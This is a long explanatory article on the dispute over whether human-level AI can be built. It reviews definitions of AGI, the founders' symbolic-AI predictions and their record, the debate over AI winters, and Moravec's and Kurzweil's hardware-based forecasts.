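# Can human-level AI be built? The long dispute, the calls for a new paradigm, and the record of the predictions

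## What the dispute is about

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that can do the intellectual work a typical adult can do, such as following an argument, learning a new office job or planning a journey. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether anyone can build one. Programs that reason by explicit rules dominated the field for its first decades, and networks that learn from examples dominate it now. In both periods, some people expected the methods of the day to produce human-level AI, while critics replied that no computer program could, or that the field needed a new approach.

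The answer now matters well outside universities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, treats the arrival of human-level AI as something governments should already have plans for, whatever the exact odds.

### Possibility, method and date

People who argue about human-level AI often mix up three questions: whether any machine could reach it, whether current methods could reach it if improved and scaled up, and when it will arrive.

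The answers only partly determine each other. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible must also think that present methods will fail and that it will never be built. But someone who thinks it is possible may still doubt that present methods can achieve it, and a forecaster who predicts it for 2040 may expect it to come from a technique that nobody has invented yet.

Someone can consistently believe that human-level AI is possible, that current methods will not produce it, and that its arrival date is unknown. For example, a biologist who regards the brain as a physical mechanism may see no reason in principle why engineers could not build another with the same abilities. She may also have read about AI systems that pick up accidental regularities in their training data and then fail on new cases, and doubt that more data will fix this. She would then think the date depends on a discovery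 nobody has made.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds a fairly similar view to the biologist's. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) described the same kind of failure and thought the path to human-level AI unclear. But she was more cautious than the biologist about method, and called it a matter of debate whether more network layers and more data would be enough or whether something fundamental was missing.

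Evidence that settles one question can leave the others open. Several founders of AI expected human-level machines within a generation. They were wrong about the date and probably about their method, but a missed deadline is almost no evidence about whether such machines are possible. Similarly, if a critic says that some kind of system will never do a certain task and it later does, the critic was wrong about what that method can do, but the date of human-level AI is no clearer than before.

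### What would count as human-level

Much of the disagreement about dates is about what the machine has to do. The definition at the start is fairly modest. The machine has to match a typical adult, not the best expert, and only at intellectual work, so a machine without hands could qualify, whatever it cost.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is stricter: unaided machines must do every task, from plumbing to tax law, better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is looser in one respect. Its definition uses the plural "machines", so a large collection of specialised machines could satisfy it together, even if no single one had general intelligence.

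Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now the most common name for human-level AI, and it has no agreed test. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to most economically valuable work, which leaves open what "most" covers. Ryan Greenblatt sets a much higher standard, a system that at least equals the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten abilities, following a psychological theory of human cognition, and score AI systems against a well-educated adult. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the serious gaps. Holden Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" by its effects on society, which must be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by a list of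 abilities.

The choice of definition can move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of existing by 2047, while the median year for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. The 69-year gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That may be part of it, but they also report that different framings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, so the wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the gap too.

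It is easy to lose track of which definition a forecast uses. Sarma and colleagues warn readers about this, but their summary describes HLMI as machines that outperform people at every task, and they later describe it as machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. Language models drafted most of their RAND text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The weaker definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A reader who applies it to the 2047 forecast will think the surveyed researchers were more pessimistic than they were.

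Forecasters also differ about which stage of AI's development they are predicting. A capability may first exist inside one laboratory, then spread into ordinary products, and later affect wages or productivity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may well be shorter.

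### Symbolic AI, neural networks and language models

Symbolic AI consists of programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things, such as a block, a patient or a fever. The program typically searches the combinations the rules allow until it finds one that meets the goal. In the "expert systems" of the 1980s, the rules came from interviews with specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes one called XCON, which turned customers' requirements into working configurations for the computer maker DEC and had 480 rules in its first release. An engineer could trace a mistake back through the chain of rules that produced it, but people had to write every rule.

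A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose connection strengths come from examples rather than from a programmer. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight, or strength, of that connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). In the earliest networks, f was a simple threshold. To train the network, researchers show it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and change each weight slightly to reduce the error. Nilsson (2010) explains in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that such networks spread their information throughout the connections, while symbolic programs keep it in separate lists. Mitchell warns that standard terms like "neural" and "learning" suggest a closer likeness to brains and people than the systems have.

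A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that its builders first train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. To produce an answer, the LLM picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Builders now usually train the network further by trial and reward, in which it produces many answers and they adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely. So "predicts the next word" correctly describes how an LLM produces text, but leaves out much of the training that shapes which text it produces.

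### What a paradigm is

People who think AI needs something other than its current methods often say it needs a new paradigm. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm in Kuhn's sense is a shared set of methods, model problems and standards that guides a research field. It usually grows out of an admired achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, from which students learn what a good problem looks like and what counts as solving it. Most research then extends that achievement to new cases. Results that don't fit may pile up until scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and adopt a rival. Kuhn used the word loosely, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 senses of it in his book.

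AI researchers use the word "paradigm" even more loosely. Nilsson's chapter "Controversies and Alternative Paradigms" covers neural networks, robots built around simple behaviours, simulated evolution and several ways of handling uncertainty. These approaches coexisted, whereas Kuhn expected a mature science to have one paradigm at a time.

Symbolic AI probably came closest to being a paradigm in the strict sense. Haigh found, in Communications of the ACM, that the major textbooks of the 1970s and early 1980s covered nothing else. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Generations of students studied the same model program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. But the later change of methods does not fit Kuhn's account neatly, because neural network researchers worked for decades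 under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and their work came to be called "AI" only after it had succeeded.

People who call for a new paradigm can want very different things. Some want to train neural networks on a different task, which an existing laboratory could do with next year's model, while others want to give up neural networks altogether.

### A short timeline

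- 1950: Alan Turing asks whether machines can think and proposes a test by written conversation.
- 1956: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon hold the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launches AI as a field.
- 1958: The US Navy demonstrates Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network.
- 1969: Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks, and money for neural networks becomes scarce.
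- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill delivers a damning review of AI in Britain. The US Congress bars ARPA, the military research agency that had paid for much of AI, from funding work without a direct military use.
- 1983: The agency, by now called DARPA, returns to AI with its Strategic Computing Initiative, while Japan pursues its Fifth Generation project and companies invest in expert systems.
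- 1987: The market for specialised AI computers collapses, and DARPA abandons its flagship project for a self-driving vehicle.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which reaches 100 million users within two months.
- February 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and describes it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".
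- Late 2026: The dispute continues, now with some people claiming that AGI has already arrived.

### When the first AI winter began

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and confidence after AI has fallen short of expectations. The phrase dates from 1984, when a panel at the main American AI conference discussed the danger of a collapse. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which self-driving vehicles failed, start-ups went out of business, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He called it unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

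Historians broadly agree about that winter of the late 1980s, but not about when it ended. Some say 1993 or 2000, and Haigh describes a slump of two decades. The dispute is over whether there was an earlier winter. A common account dates a first one from 1974 to 1980, and Mitchell also places one in the 1970s, after the Lighthill report and an equally negative American study. Jim Howe of Edinburgh University, which Lighthill's report had hurt, wrote that "the AI winter" began in 1973 and lasted a decade.

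Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 2003 edition of their standard textbook, instead use the name "AI winter" for the period that followed the boom of the 1980s. Nilsson likewise puts his section on the AI winter after his chapters on the Japanese and American projects of that decade. Pamela McCorduck published the first major history of AI in 1979, before the phrase existed. She described a field that had grown from ten pioneers at Dartmouth to nearly 1,000 people at the international conference of 1977.

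Haigh goes furthest, arguing in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the winter of the 1970s never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the leading American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, or one in every eleven members of the society. The term "artificial intelligence" also appeared in print more often through the decade.

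I think this argument against a general collapse is too strong to dismiss, but membership of a society measures interest, not funding. Haigh allows that the few famous laboratories that depended on military contracts may have suffered, and their staff and graduates later wrote most of the memoirs. Most likely, funding fell in Britain and at some leading American laboratories while the field as a whole kept growing.

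The dating matters because people cite the winters as proof that a method had failed. The 1970s winter is weak evidence of that. According to Haigh, the research council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. The American restrictions grew out of worries about military influence on universities. The 1980s bust is better evidence about the technology. Companies that bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. But general cuts to the US budget also played some part in the bust.

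### Where the parties divide

One side holds that existing methods are enough to build human-level AI. The founders of AI believed this about symbolic programs. Many researchers now believe it about neural networks, given enough scaling (improving a system mainly by adding computing power, data and size). Opponents of this view ask whether the errors of today's systems shrink as the systems grow, or whether some come from the design and will stay.

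Another party holds that no computer program can have human-level intelligence. Nilsson separates the claim that the mind is not a machine from the claim that it is not a computer. Someone who holds only the second can still accept that engineers might one day build an artificial brain that is not a computer. Here the dispute is about whether thinking is a form of computation, and whether a machine would understand anything just because it did everything a person can do.

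Those who call for a new approach think human-level AI is possible but that the leading methods of their day will not reach it. They disagree about what is missing. Advocates of neural networks said it was learning, and some roboticists said it was a body. Advocates of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, said it was a way to reason with vague concepts. The current candidate is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including after the system acts.

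Even within these parties, people disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, and the question is whether such forecasts deserve any trust. Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

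## The founders' case for symbolic programs

The researchers who first predicted human-level AI had working programs to support their optimism. By late 1957 one program could prove theorems, another played a fair game of draughts, and a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music. Two of them, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, also had a theory of why such programs worked, and it seemed to apply to thinking in general.

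### Heuristic search

Computers of the 1950s were already good at problems with a known procedure, such as scheduling a factory. Most problems that managers face have no such procedure. Simon's example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who has to find words rather than numbers. He and Newell believed that people handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but aren't guaranteed to work. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992), Newell learned of the idea as a student, when he took every class taught by the mathematician George Polya.

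Newell and Simon (1976) later set out the theory in general terms in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. Stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. The problem is then solved by generating candidates until one passes the test. An unguided generator may take too long, so a good heuristic makes it more selective and has it produce promising candidates earlier.

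The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw in the mid-1950s, applied this to proofs in formal logic. One of its heuristics, according to the chapter *Allen Newell* in *This Could Be Important*, was working backwards. To prove a statement C, a program can look for a rule that would yield C from another statement B, then try to prove B. If it reaches something already known, it has a proof.

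The General Problem Solver (GPS), of about 1957, was an attempt to separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. Its main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and applies an operation that reduces it. Newell and Simon explain this with a school algebra problem, in which 5X + 3 = 2X + 15 must be turned into an expression of the form "X = some number". The 2X on the right is out of place, and subtracting it from both sides leaves 3X + 3 = 15. The 3 on the left is also out of place, and removing it leaves 3X = 12. Dividing by 3 gives X = 4. The search never made a wrong move, because each step depended on what was still wrong with the last expression.

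Many of the mechanisms in GPS came from records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. Newell and Simon therefore saw the program as a theory of human thought as well as a piece of engineering, which is largely why they expected it to generalise.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

By 1976 Newell and Simon had turned this expectation into an explicit claim. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures built from symbols. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. An ordinary computer qualifies, and they thought a human being does too.

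The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" here means action with the same scope as a person's, within some limits of speed and complexity.

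Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. With that theory, doctors knew what kind of cause to look for before anyone had identified most of the germs. Newell and Simon offered two main kinds of evidence. The first was that programs could do more every year. Chess programs, for example, had gone from legal play to the level of serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. The second was that models built from symbols had become the leading explanations of human problem solving and long-term memory.

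They also cited the lack of a specific rival theory, which is weaker evidence. They considered two rivals, the psychological schools of behaviourism and Gestalt theory, and dismissed both as too vague to explain intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. They did not discuss neural networks as a rival.

### Why chess seemed to matter so much

If intelligence is heuristic search through symbol structures, then success at chess should carry over to other tasks. The programmer would need new symbols and new rules of thumb, but the underlying process would be the same. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought they could isolate the principles of intelligence in chess as easily as anywhere else. John McCarthy argued more carefully that how a problem gets solved depends more on the problem than on the solver, and that chess therefore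 requires looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck also mention the obvious objection that plenty of brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else. A less obvious objection is that in chess, as in algebra, somebody has already decided what the symbols are, which moves are legal and what counts as winning. Newell and Simon conceded in 1976 that it was still a research question how a system might set up a problem for itself.

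Their own example shows how much this can matter. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the task is to cover the rest with 31 dominoes. A program could spend a very long time trying arrangements. But the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. Nearly all the intelligence needed here is in seeing that colour is relevant, which heuristic search through arrangements of dominoes would never reveal.

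### What the founders predicted

Alan Turing made the earliest of the famous forecasts, and in some ways the most modest. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, summarise this as a 30 percent pass rate by 2000. Holding a five-minute conversation is much easier than doing a typical adult's intellectual work, so this was not strictly a timeline prediction for human-level AI. Chatbots built on large language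 models now roughly meet Turing's standard, about two decades later than he predicted.

Simon was bolder. On 14 November 1957 he gave a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published as their joint work. He warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". He then said that machines already existed that think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He put no date on that, but he gave four other predictions ten years each:

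- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. As Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out, this took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That was thirty years after the deadline.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. None had by 1967, and five years later theorem proving was still a recognised disappointment.
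- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This is hard to grade, since nobody had said which critics or how many. Simon already had one competent judge's word that the Illinois computer's music was interesting.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. This came closest. But even in 1976 Newell and Simon claimed dominance only for parts of cognitive psychology, and they were grading their own prediction.

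The statistician and codebreaker I. J. Good kept revising his forecasts for AI, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI research. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. That was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

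Unlike Simon, Good thought the main difficulty might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. A machine equal to a human baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to Newton only slightly more than that. If he was right, skill at board games was poor evidence of progress, because a machine could have it without solving the main difficulty.

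Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. The prediction is hard to count as a failure because he wrote "may". He was much less guarded in 1967, when he said he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". It was not solved in that time, on any ordinary reading of "generation".

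### Two misleading quotations

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, though people often quote it as a forecast that machines would replace everybody by 1980. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that each party should do the work where its relative advantage is greatest, even if the other party could do that work as well. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in manual work on rough ground, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and face-to-face services.

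Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. That seems right, since HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task. But Simon's point about comparative advantage concerned which jobs it would pay to automate. He claimed separately, and without exceptions, that machines would be technically able to do any work a person could do. Machines in 1980 could not, so the prediction failed even on the charitable reading.

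The other quotation probably should not be in the record. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether a copy survived.

The article's other errors support the denial, which would be weak evidence by itself because the quotation was embarrassing. The article misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Turing "Ronald". It describes Shakey as ready to explore the moon for months without instructions, when the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the project, said the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit, so the demonstrations Darrach described seeing never took place.

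Minsky later said that he had been a realist at the time and had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no source for McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, or for Minsky endorsing it before 1981, so the estimate may reflect what they thought after the disappointments. Minsky did publish the 1967 prediction, so setting aside the *Life* quotation does not show that he was a cautious forecaster.

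### Shannon's doubts

Some of the founders' colleagues were more careful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, agreed in 1961 that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But he added that the imitation might be extremely slow, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do.

Shannon also thought that computers of the day worked very differently from brains. One wrong connection would usually make a computer malfunction, whereas a brain survives the loss of many parts. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function and no single component had an easily described job. That sounds a lot like a neural network, but in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two,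 and had higher hopes for heuristic programming. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

At the 1961 discussion where Shannon made the first of these remarks, Minsky said that the IBM 704, given more memory, could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. A 2015 Samsung phone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

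A well-informed person in the early 1960s could have doubted the short timelines. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of study but would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40, though he admits that he cannot remove hindsight from this guess. Armstrong and colleagues, however, judge that the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, because the leading experts wrote it. An outside critic such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965, would have seemed less reliable. By 1972 the optimists were a minority even among specialists, and about three-quarters of those in a survey that Donald Michie reported expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years.

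### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

The main technical reason the programs stalled was combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets bigger. If every position in a search leads to B new ones, looking D steps ahead means examining about B^D positions.

Suppose a chess player always has 30 legal moves and a computer examines a million positions a second. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, positions, which takes under a second. Looking six moves ahead takes 12 minutes, eight takes over a week, and ten takes almost 19 years. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further in the same time. A heuristic that cuts the 30 moves to the 3 most promising helps far more. It reduces the ten-move search to 59,049 positions, although it has to pick the right 3 moves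 each time.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's 1972 survey of AI and replies from other scientists. Lighthill named failure to recognise combinatorial explosion as the one general cause of the field's disappointments, and he applied the idea to a program's knowledge as well as its moves. Ten facts can be combined in 1,024 ways if each is either used or left out. Twenty facts give over a million combinations, and thirty give over a billion. A method that handles a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one. Lighthill admired Winograd's SHRDLU but thought it had the same limitation. He wrote that a large computer was only just sufficient for slow conversation about a table-top, and that combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject.

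Lighthill's second argument, probably the more damaging one, was that the successful programs worked because people had put detailed knowledge of the subject into them. Chess programs had reached the standard of an experienced county club player in England, but human experts had designed the function that judged each position, and the machine contributed mainly speed. General problem solvers, which were supposed to show that the method itself was intelligent, had always performed disappointingly on real problems.

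McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, as the word is usually used, is a device for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill had missed the point about knowledge, since much of the field's work was on how to represent knowledge in a computer. Both replies are fair. Combinatorial explosion doesn't rule out human-level AI, because people face it too and cope. But McCarthy conceded that some of the predictions had been wrong. He wrote that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had believed any problem could be fitted into them, had published dates on that basis, and "were mistaken". He had himself bet £250 on better computer chess by 1978, and said he would not be extremely surprised to lose.

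Lighthill's own forecasts were partly right. Able scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He sided with those who thought that highly general systems with a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he was right. But he was wrong to think that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach.

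### What the failures did to the hypothesis

The missed dates did little to weaken the physical symbol system hypothesis as Newell and Simon had worded it. Its claim of sufficiency has no deadline and no limit on size, so defenders can always say that a failed program was too small or badly organised. This makes the claim hard to refute by experiment, which is a problem for a hypothesis that Newell and Simon called empirical.

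Deep Blue fulfilled Simon's chess prediction but undermined the expectation that success at chess would carry over to other tasks. It was a machine for playing chess, and beating Kasparov brought nobody much closer to a program that could draft a sick-leave policy. It also won by searching on an enormous scale. In 1976 Newell and Simon had called brute-force search a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed, and noted that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches. They expected master-level play to need something like 50,000 stored patterns. The prediction therefore came true by a method they had come to doubt, and the win revealed much less about human intelligence than they had hoped.

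The claim of necessity is easier to test, because a single system with general intelligence that was not a physical symbol system would refute it. But large neural networks are hard to classify. They run on digital computers, which are symbol systems by Newell and Simon's definition, but most of what they have learned is stored in connection strengths rather than in expressions that designate things. Whether a generally intelligent network would count for or against the hypothesis depends on whether one describes the computer or the network running on it.

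Newell treated the early programs as unfinished. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), he focused increasingly on the inflexibilities that had kept the Logic Theorist, GPS and his chess program from developing into a general theory of mind, and he spent his last decade on a successor, Soar.

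## The case that more computing power and learning will be enough

The founders' programs ran on very weak computers, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this explained most of their disappointments. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He estimated that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS available in 1960 and still had no more in 1990, because research groups bought cheaper machines as prices fell. He thought matching a housefly would take about 100 MIPS.

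If Moravec was right, the failures before 1990 are weak evidence of what machines can do with enough computing power. People who think no new paradigm is needed usually also claim that a general learning method, given enough computation and data, will learn most of what the founders tried to write down by hand.

### Moravec's estimate

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

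The multiplication is correct, but the factor of 100,000 is doubtful. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only 30,000 times as large. For the factor to be 100,000, the retina would have to be about a third of that volume.

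Counting neurons gives a lower figure. Anders Sandberg noted in a peer commentary on Moravec's paper (1998) that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio would reduce the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg wrote, apparently by mistake, that Moravec's number might be too small. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had once used neuron counts himself and got 10 million MIPS. He came to prefer volume because one large neuron with thousands of connections might do the work of many small ones. Sandberg also counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS.

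Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check is weak.

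These estimates range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. Because computing power was growing exponentially, a tenfold error in the estimate changes the date by only 3.3 doublings. Moravec put the machines available to AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. To reach 100 million MIPS, they needed to become 200,000 times faster, which is just under 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate of the late 1990s, they would reach it around 2016. At one every 18 months it would be 2024, and at one every two years 2033. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

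They probably have. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Its peak speed is about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second, and 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions per second. The two units are not quite equivalent, and few programs reach the peak, but the forecast is very close for one made 27 years earlier.

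His forecast for memory was much less accurate. Moravec thought that each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stored about one byte, so the machine would also need 100 million megabytes. He expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it had since the earliest computers. The RTX 5090 has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly 3,000 times less than his estimate.

Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware for it. He thought machines would take about another half century to match the last human skills, such as moving about and dealing with people. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

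### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument with a higher estimate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

Kurzweil also had a theory of why computers keep improving. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones:

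V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, t is time and W₀ is the initial knowledge. This is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises. Kurzweil's historical data fitted this pattern, as the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. But the equations add little independent support, because Kurzweil assumed the feedback that produces the curve.

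On a curve this steep, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the predicted date only slightly. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the details of each neuron and connection. Under the formula he fitted, this thousandfold increase delays a $1,000 machine that matches the brain only from 2023 to the early 2030s. Hardware has fallen behind the formula, however. The RTX 5090 performs about a hundredth of 10¹⁶ calculations per second at standard precision, although it is much faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks.

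Kurzweil went on to predict that a "Singularity", a period of change too fast for unenhanced people to follow, would come in 2045. According to the AI Impacts reconstruction *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. A trillion dollars a year would then buy 10²⁶, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, the computing power added each year would be a billion times larger. His critics deny that calculations per second can be treated as an amount of intelligence, as this argument does.

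### Are ideas the bottleneck?

An engineer with a machine as fast as the brain would still have to work out what to run on it. Kurzweil accepted this and called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His main answer was to copy the brain's design by scanning it in great detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by 2030. In place of the missing ideas about intelligence, this answer relies on a separate and very difficult forecast about brain scanning.

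Moravec thought computing power determined how fast AI progressed. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked why, in that case, the field shouldn't fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have adequate hardware in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thereby conceded that AI needed many discoveries as well as faster machines.

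Hanson also objected that faster hardware had brought progress in chess, vision and speech recognition, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no obvious reason for a faster processor to help with those. Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, likewise thought that speed would not settle how to represent complex knowledge, space or time.

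Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most of the field believed. He noted that nobody expects a mouse to achieve human intelligence, though its brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's. AI researchers, he said, had worked with machines a hundred million times too weak. His argument supports the claim that scale is necessary, but not that it is sufficient, because a whale's brain is larger than a person's.

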